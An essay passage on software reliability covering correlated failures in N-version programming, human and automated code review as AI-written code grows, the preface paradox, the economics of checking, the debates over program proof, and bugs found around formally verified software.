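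High detection rates for individual checks can be misleading if nobody knows how much the checks overlap. A team that assumes the checks are independent will multiply their miss rates and may conclude that almost nothing gets through. An experiment in the 1980s tested the independence assumption on programs written by different people.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

N-version programming means running several teams' versions of a program and comparing their outputs. With three or more versions, a majority vote can override one that is wrong.

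Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar signals whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone and agreed not to discuss the project. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests, and 27 did. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

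Six of the 27 versions never failed, and the worst gave a wrong result on fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if each had failed independently at its own rate. On two cases, eight versions failed at once. Many of the shared failures involved versions written by students at both universities, so having the same teachers probably doesn't explain those failures.

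The faults help to explain the pattern. One programmer wrote y[i] instead of y[j] in an array index, which looks like a slip, and Knight and Leveson class it as a fault that did not produce shared failures. Four other programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer, when testing whether three points lie on a line, allowed for an angle of zero but not for one of 180 degrees. The last two faults are mistakes about mathematics, and working alone does not protect programmers from a mistake that others find equally natural.

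About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Shared faults may be common because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Compilers and tests may also catch individual slips more easily, leaving mostly shared mistakes. The programmers named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the most difficult, which supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

One result conflicts with the earlier evidence on overconfidence. The 21 programmers who estimated the reliability of their own programs put it at 75% to 100%, and most of the programs turned out to be more reliable than the programmers had estimated. But they were estimating how often a program would work, and a program that is right on 99.9% of cases can still contain a fault, as most of these did.

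Voting did reduce failures, by a factor of roughly 18. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a single version failed on average about once in 1,400 cases, and a group of three about once in 25,000. If the failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed only about once in 900,000 cases, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of more than 30.

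### The dispute over independence

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They said it had measured a "casual programming process", with inadequate testing and no proper rules for keeping the programmers apart. Avizienis argued that better methods would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

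In their reply, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their versions had failed less often than those in UCLA's experiments, wherever UCLA had published a failure rate. One of UCLA's rates was 27%, though the inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. Knight and Leveson also said they had isolated their programmers in the same way as UCLA.

UCLA's strongest evidence was a later experiment with six versions, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because a vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, whether their faults are identical or different. They had seen different faults do this in their own programs, and *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) gives a fuller account. UCLA had not tested whether its versions failed independently. It had also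 given its programmers a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, which left them less room to write different programs.

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a NASA-led experiment that settled much of the argument. It used 20 program versions from four universities, written by a method close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, the NASA-led group included one of their critics and reached the same conclusion they had, that the versions did not fail independently.

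Some criticisms still limit the conclusions. The programmers were students, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and all 27 solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson themselves said that the result might not extend to other programs. They warned against calculating the reliability of N-version programming by assuming that the versions fail independently, but they did not claim the technique was useless. More testing may not solve the problem. In a later study of eight versions, Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind shared failures.

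### Situations that lead many people into the same error

If programmers make the same errors because of the task, some errors should be predictable from the task alone. Huang and Strigini (2023), in *HEDF*, propose a method for predicting them before anyone has written the code. It uses what psychologists know about human error to look for situations in which many programmers are likely to introduce the same fault.

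People sometimes forget a step that comes after the main goal, which psychologists call a postcompletion error. For example, people who withdraw money from a cash machine sometimes leave their card behind because they already have their money. A programmer can make this kind of error by writing code that prints a table correctly but forgetting the blank line that the specification requires after it. In an experiment by Huang, about 42% of the programmers made a postcompletion error in the same way.

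If three programmers work independently and each has a 42% chance of making the same error, the chance that at least two make it and outvote the third is about 38%. Voting is then hardly better than relying on one programmer. Changing the specification so that the last step is harder to overlook, or adding a test for that step, would help more. These situations are hard to recognise in advance, and a method that flagged half of every specification would give programmers little guidance.

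Language models have made this research relevant again. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started to generate many programs from one specification with them, which used to cost too much for most projects. Ten programs from one model share the same training, so there is even less reason to assume they will fail independently than there was with 27 students. Anyone who wants to rely on a vote between them should first measure how often they fail together.

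### Code review when output doubles

A second reader is useful only if they have time to read. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

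The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they could attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest came from changes that affected everyone at once, which may have involved AI.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company filled the gap mainly with automated reviewers.

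| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes roughly tripled, so the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The number that drew a written comment from a person also rose, by about two-thirds. Reviewers were doing more work in total but far less per change. The company's records don't show whether an approval without a comment followed a careful reading or was given out of habit, as a pilot's answer to a checklist can be.

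Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence about faults that take longer to appear, because someone must notice a problem before a change is reversed, and fewer people were now reading the code. The study also had no data on faults reported by customers or failures in live use. The company had set no limit on spending on AI tools, so other firms may see smaller gains in output.

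Whether automated review can replace human readers depends on which faults it catches as well as how many. By the end of the study, about 90% of the company's pull requests were labelled as AI-written. If the reviewing tool tends to misread a specification in the same way as the tool that wrote the code, the review will add much less than its detection rate suggests. The study did not measure this. The nearest evidence comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compared reviews of scientific papers. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. An AI reviewer and a human overlapped only 5.1% of the time, so pairing them added more than pairing two AI reviewers. Those figures count the criticisms that reviewers shared, not the faults they all missed, and reviewing a paper is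 a different task from reviewing code. A company could test this directly by planting known faults in AI-written changes and recording which ones the tool and the human reviewers each catch.

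## What an unverified model of a program is worth

Until someone tests a program or reads it independently, the main evidence that it works is its author's mental model of it. The error rates and experiments described so far suggest that an untested model deserves less confidence than programmers usually give it. That conclusion depends on several assumptions, some of which hold only within limits.

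### The argument from fallibility

The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Skilled people make errors at a rate they can estimate from similar past work.
2. They cannot reliably tell which of their beliefs are wrong from how sure they feel.
3. They can usually get evidence that doesn't depend on those beliefs, at a small cost compared with the harm an error could do.
4. Therefore, before they check a piece of work, their confidence in it should match the track record of similar work.

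Horner and Symons found 11 papers on error rates that each covered at least five projects. The averages in these papers, and in Horner's analysis of the Linux operating system, ranged from 0.5 to 3 errors per 100 lines, with no clear improvement between 1978 and 2018. An individual project may be far from the average. In a study of banking software, the standard deviation (a measure of how much the figures vary) was slightly larger than the average. The Linux figure came from a tool that flags suspicious code without running it, and such tools often flag harmless code too.

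A rough defect rate is enough here, though. Even the lowest average in the survey is about 20 times too high for a programmer to be 95% sure that an unchecked 200-line module has no defects, and that average is for software that had already been tested.

Deciding which past work counts as similar is harder. Suppose checks have found faults in ten of a programmer's 100 modules in a familiar language, and in two of their five modules in a new one. For the next module in the new language, a fault estimate of 10% is probably too low, and 40% rests on only five cases. The right figure is debatable, but nothing in the record supports 1%. The programmer may argue that this module is unusually simple, which is a fair point if their simple modules have had fewer faults.

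A programmer's unease does give some information about where faults are. Suppose one module in ten is faulty, and a programmer feels uneasy about 60% of the faulty modules and 20% of the sound ones. Then 25% of the modules that worry them are faulty, compared with about 5% of the rest. Unease is a good reason to check a module first. But feeling sure about a module only lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 5%, and a programmer who checked only the worrying modules would miss 40% of the faulty ones.

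Outside evidence is easy to get for a small function, which a programmer can test in seconds, and it is getting easier to get for systems that used to be very hard to test. *Specula* (2026) describes an automated tool that writes a formal model of a program and searches the model's possible states for violations of its rules. The tool found 249 bugs, 207 of them new, in 48 systems. The researchers had reported 89, and developers had so far confirmed 68. But it is still hard to check a simulation whose right answer is unknown, or to show by testing that a system will run for a billion hours. In those cases, confidence has to rest partly on reasoning, which can also be wrong.

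### The preface paradox

A programmer can hold beliefs about a module that cannot all be true. After rereading its 200 lines, they believe that each line is right and that nothing is missing. They also believe the module contains a fault, because most of their earlier modules did.

Makinson's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965) described the same problem for authors. It quoted a 1952 mathematics textbook whose author thanked his colleagues and took the blame for the errors "to be found herein". An author whose readers have corrected earlier books has good reason to expect errors in the new one, while still believing each statement in it. Yet philosophers had commonly thought it absurd that someone could rationally hold inconsistent beliefs.

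Makinson tentatively answered that each belief can be rational even though the whole set is not. He admitted that this has an unwelcome consequence, because an author who wants a rational set must change some beliefs without knowing which. A programmer is in a better position, since a failed test can give reason to suspect particular lines.

Dropping either side of the contradiction works badly. A programmer who stops believing that the module has a fault is ignoring their own record, and one who stops believing in any of the lines can't continue, because writing the next function means relying on the last one. The programmer can instead keep both beliefs and reject the rule that someone who believes two things separately must also believe them together. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, calls that rule unreliable for reasoning from uncertain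 information, but partly defends it as a "lossy" rule. Joining two beliefs loses little certainty, but joining 200 can lose most of it.

If a programmer is 99.5% sure of each line in a 200-line module and errors are independent, the chance that every line is right is 0.995^200, or about 37%. The programmer can therefore be nearly sure of each line and still reasonably think the module probably has a fault.

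Confidence in each line and confidence in the whole module limit each other even if errors are not independent, because the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the individual lines. A programmer who is 99.99% sure of every line in a 200-line module must therefore give the module at least a 98% chance of being right. If half of their earlier modules had faults, they are too sure of the lines.

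Jacquette's *Logic of the Preface Paradox* starts from a version in which an author thinks it highly probable both that everything in the book is true and that the book contains errors. Those claims conflict, because their probabilities cannot both be above one half. Jacquette removes the conflict by indexing the claims differently. For a programmer, one claim might describe how the module looks on rereading and the other how similar modules have turned out. The programmer still has to decide which to act on, and the record of similar modules is the better guide because it includes errors that rereading missed.

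### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

A programmer may have a detailed argument that a failure is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied arguments of this kind about catastrophes, including fears that the Large Hadron Collider might endanger humanity. They point out that such an argument gives the chance of catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. Let X be the failure and A the statement "the argument is sound". Then:

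P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) means the chance of failure if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) the chance if it isn't.

Suppose an argument puts the chance of failure at one in a million. The argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, failure is 1% likely:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00010099

The total risk is about one in 10,000, or 100 times the argument's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. A more refined argument that put the risk at one in a billion, but was just as likely to be flawed, would reduce the total by only about 1%. Halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve the total.

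The probability of failure if the argument is flawed is usually a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. The chance of a flaw is easier to estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions in medical research, which suggests that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11% of the statistical results were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. Many of those errors would not have changed a paper's conclusion, but a 1% chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic assumption for an argument that nobody else has checked.

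Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in the background theory, in the model of the particular case and in the calculations. Rechecking the calculations finds only the last kind. Bentley reasoned correctly in his proof of binary search, but he used a model in which integers have no upper limit. Engineers left a conversion unprotected on Ariane 5 because they relied on limits that were right for Ariane 4.

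Doubt about an argument could in principle lower an estimate of risk as well as raise it. But if the estimate is one in a million, doubt usually raises it, because almost any other figure is higher. If the estimate is 10%, a small chance of a flaw in the argument hardly matters.

### How much checking is worth doing

Let p be the chance of an error in a piece of work, d the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, and L the loss that catching it would avoid. On average the check saves p × d × L, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that.

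Suppose d is 0.7 and L is 100 hours of work. A programmer who makes one error per 100 lines has roughly a 2% chance of making an error in a two-line change. With p at 2%, up to 1.4 hours of checking is justified. An overconfident programmer who puts p at 0.3% will spend at most about 13 minutes, and so will refuse a one-hour check that would have saved them a net 0.4 hours on average.

Checking isn't always worthwhile under this rule. If p really is 0.3%, the same one-hour check takes 0.79 hours more than it saves. Checking too little is the greater worry only because people tend to underestimate p, as Panko's students did.

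Each check reduces the value of the next one, because the work is less likely to still contain an error. The table assumes that every check catches 70% of errors and that the checks miss errors independently.

| Check | Chance of an error beforehand | Most time worth spending |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0% | 84 minutes |
| Second, after one pass | 0.6% | 26 minutes |
| Third, after two passes | 0.2% | 8 minutes |

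A second check that overlaps with the first is worth less than this. False alarms add to the work a check takes, because somebody has to investigate them. L also has to include the losses from rare disasters. A programmer who counts only the loss from a typical fault will spend too little on checking code that could destroy a rocket.

### The dispute over program proof

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that a mathematical proof would not assure programmers that a program is correct, even though it covers every possible input instead of a sample and so seems to escape these calculations. According to the paper, mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, restate it and use the result. Even then they can be wrong for years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for 11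 years before somebody found a fatal flaw. The paper argued that proofs about programs don't get this scrutiny because they are so long and dull that nobody reads them.

They also objected that what people want from a program starts as an informal idea, so nobody can formally prove that the specification captures it. Comparing a program with its specification is useful only if the two are independent, but in practice programmers change each to fit the other. Real specifications are also huge and keep changing. The French national railway's payroll, for example, had more than 3,000 pay rates. They predicted that an automatic verifier would never return the message "VERIFIED" for a real program.

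The designers of Euclid, a language meant for verified programs, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected programmers to verify every program. De Millo and colleagues warned of a "Titanic effect", in which a system built on such confidence in proof would fail badly when it did fail.

Some practitioners welcomed the paper. Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, wrote in *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that it had explained why he should not look for formal proofs of his company's programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected. In his account of his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he says that the paper made some excellent observations but offered a false choice between engineering with no verification and a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in. The argument continued for decades. In *A Polemical Overreach?*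 (2019), Lipton reports that a colleague of the editor Harry Lewis criticised the paper's tone when Lewis chose it for a collection of classics.

Substantial programs have been verified, despite the prediction that none would be. Recto (2020), in *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses*, points to CompCert, a compiler for C, and seL4, the core of an operating system. A program checks every step of their proofs, so the proofs don't need patient human readers. The checking program's record can give people reason to trust it, as with any other check, though De Millo and colleagues had called such trust blind faith. Their point about informal requirements has held up better.

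In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer attacked verification for a different reason. His article *Program verification* argues that people can prove things about algorithms, which are abstract, but not about programs, which cause events in physical machines. No proof can rule out an overheating computer or a faulty chip.

*Editorial Process Verification*, a letter from ten researchers (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989), called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". It said he had invented the goal of an absolute guarantee in order to attack it. Fetzer replied that he was attacking a position Tony Hoare had published. Fetzer said he had never called verification useless, but objected to doing it in the false belief that it could guarantee how a program would perform.

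*Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, by Barwise, reviews the calmer replies. Bevier, Smith and Young held that the gap between a physical circuit and its mathematical description is too small to matter much. Dobson and Randell said that a proof gives evidence that a program will run correctly but doesn't explain why it will. Barwise himself thought that a proof describes a mathematical model of the program and the computer, and applies to the real machine only as far as the model fits it. Engineers accept the same limit when they calculate the load on a bridge. He thought models of computers were better than most, because people design computers and understand them well.

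Both sides therefore accepted that a proof is not an absolute guarantee. In Ord's formula, a proof makes the chance of failure zero if its assumptions are true, but leaves the risk that an assumption about the specification, the tools or the machine is false.

*Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019) gives a short counterexample to the claim that nobody can verify a real program. If the specification is always true, every program satisfies it. The example also shows how little a proof can mean. Hillel Wayne's newsletter Computer Things gives a similar example, a function called "inc" (for increment) that subtracts one. It is provably correct if its specification requires only that it take an integer and return an integer.

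### Faults in and around verified software

Tests of verified software have mostly found faults outside the proved part. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that when Yang and colleagues tested C compilers in 2011, they found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages. In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three verified systems that run across several machines. Most involved false assumptions at the boundary between verified and unverified code.

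The article that describes Yang's result also reports a more recent test, from April 2026. Ten AI agents had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. They proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. The article's author then had another AI agent run the program on more than 105 million generated inputs over about 19 hours.

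The agent found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. The proof had assumed that the runtime was correct. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. If n was the largest 64-bit number, the sum overflowed and the runtime reserved only 23 bytes. This is the same kind of mistake as the one in binary search. The agent also crashed the part that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. That code read a size from the file and tried to reserve that much memory without checking it, much as OpenSSL had used the length stated in a heartbeat message without checking it.

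The clean result for the proved code is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for proof than it looks. The agent searched mainly for crashes and memory errors, many of which Lean's ordinary rules prevent even in unproved code, and there was no unproved version of the same code for comparison. The theorem about decompression also has gaps, since a pair of functions that copied data without compressing it would satisfy it. A test against files from the original zlib would expose such a fault immediately. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the new version had also passed the library's test suite.

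Even the software that checks proofs can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch in the proof checker Lean. When a function was called to get one byte at an enormous position in a text, its logical definition returned nothing, but its compiled code returned the whole text. A proof could use both answers to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's genuine computer-checked proof of the theorem is 13 million lines long, so readers are unlikely to check it by hand. The false proof worked only because it let Lean trust compiled code, an assumption Lean lists when a user asks what a proof depends on. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Wayne considers faults in proof checkers much rarer than the other ways verified code goes wrong.

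Wrong specifications are a more common problem. While preparing *Vero*, a set of software projects for testing whether AI agents can build verified programs, researchers tried to prove that the specifications were false, impossible to satisfy or inconsistent with each other. *Vero* (2026) reports 38 defects in nine of the 43 projects. Several specifications omitted a condition and so were false for some inputs. One AI system found 33 of the defects, another found 30, and 25 were on both lists. The formula for two readers gives a total of 33 × 30 / 25, or about 40, which suggests that only two remained. But these attempted proofs can reveal only specifications that conflict with the program or with logic, so they would miss a specification that describes the wrong behavior if the program satisfies it.

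A program might let every employee read salary records because somebody wrote that rule into its specification. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that a proof will confirm that the program follows its specification even when the specification contains such a mistake. It also describes the temptation, shortly before a release, to weaken a specification until a failed proof succeeds. This is hard to notice because the change looks like ordinary engineering judgement, so the article recommends reviewing changes to specifications as carefully as changes to code. Writing a specification does at least force a team to state early who should have access to what.

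A proved program is still worth running on a few ordinary inputs. The computer scientist Donald Knuth warned readers about some code because "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". Plant quotes this warning in *Breaking provably correct Leftpad*, for which he ran several proved versions of a function that pads text to a given length. Not all of them gave the output he had worked out himself.

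Most software has never been proved correct, and people still have to decide how far to trust it. At Horner and Symons's rate of one error per 100 lines after thorough testing, a program of 100,000 lines contains about 1,000 errors. The program can still be useful, because an error that is fatal in one use may be harmless in another. A long record of correct payrolls is a good reason to trust a program with the next ordinary payroll, but not with a new kind of contract. Results that look precise need particular care. Horner and Symons cite a 1997 study by Hatton, who concluded that scientific programs often printed seven or more significant digits when at most one was reliable.

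They also found that the most common error was misunderstanding the specification. A proof can catch this if a different person has written a correct formal specification. If the programmer who misread the requirements also writes the formal specification, the proof will probably show only that the program matches the misreading.

### Fallible checks, paralysis and expert judgement

Checks can be useful even though they are fallible, so the case for checking doesn't require an endless series of checks. A second check reduces the risk as long as it can catch errors that the first one missed. Similarly, Ord and colleagues say that a second independent argument reduces the remaining doubt but never removes it. In Lean, a small program called a kernel checks each step of a proof, and several people have written separate kernels in different languages. A fault in one is unlikely to appear in all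 of them, but every kernel would accept a proof of the wrong specification.

In practice, the sequence ends when another check would take more time than it saves. In the earlier example, the third check was worth only eight minutes. Where to stop depends on estimates of p, d and L, which can be wrong. A programmer can test the estimate of p against their own record and the estimate of d by planting known faults, but at some point they have to act on their estimates without checking them further.

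Under the same rule, constant self-distrust need not paralyse people. If a mistake would waste one hour instead of 100, a 2% chance of error justifies only about 50 seconds of checking. A programmer can write a single-use script, run it and look at the result. They can also build on a function that is probably right without claiming certainty. They need to remember this uncertainty only when something fails or the stakes rise.

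Experts sometimes have good reason to depart from a procedure, as when a pilot delays a routine callout to listen to a controller. This is consistent with the argument for checking, which is that experts need outside evidence, not that they must follow a particular list. But a decision to skip a check can also be wrong. Leichter reasoned that his hash table did not need bounds checks, and learned otherwise only after he put them back. An expert who often departs from a procedure can record the reason each time and see how the decisions turn out.

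### Naur and the programmer's theory

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argues in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the theory in the programmers' heads, and that the code and documents are secondary. By a theory he means the ability to explain how the program relates to the world, why each part is as it is, and how to change it when the world changes. He thought nobody could write all of this down.

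Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" describes a group of programmers who extended a compiler that another group had written. They had the full code, extensive documentation and the original group's advice, but several of their major proposals would have ruined the compiler's design by ignoring features that the documentation discussed at length. The original group saw the problems immediately and suggested simple alternatives. Later programmers worked on the compiler without that help, and after about ten years their additions had made its original structure ineffective.

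Naur also rejected the idea that a fixed method could produce good programs, borrowing an argument from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. If acting intelligently meant following rules, people would need further rules for how to follow those rules, and so on forever. Checklists and tests have the same limit, because somebody has to decide which ones apply and what their results mean. Suppose a payroll program pays a night worker for nine hours when a test expects eight. Nobody can tell from the output alone whether the extra hour is a fault or the clocks went back that night.

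Naur is right that programmers need a theory of a program to interpret a test, but that theory can still be wrong. He wrote that the final justification for a program must always be the programmer's "direct, intuitive knowledge or estimate". Given the evidence on overconfidence, programmers should check that judgment too. His examples came from his own experience and from people he knew, and they concern programs already in use, so the experts' theories had been tested against many real results. In his compiler example, the original group also checked the second group's plans from outside.

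Programmers' understanding of a program is most useful when they encounter evidence they did not predict. Bentley and Bloch both understood binary search well, but the overflow bug in their code was discovered only when it broke somebody's program.
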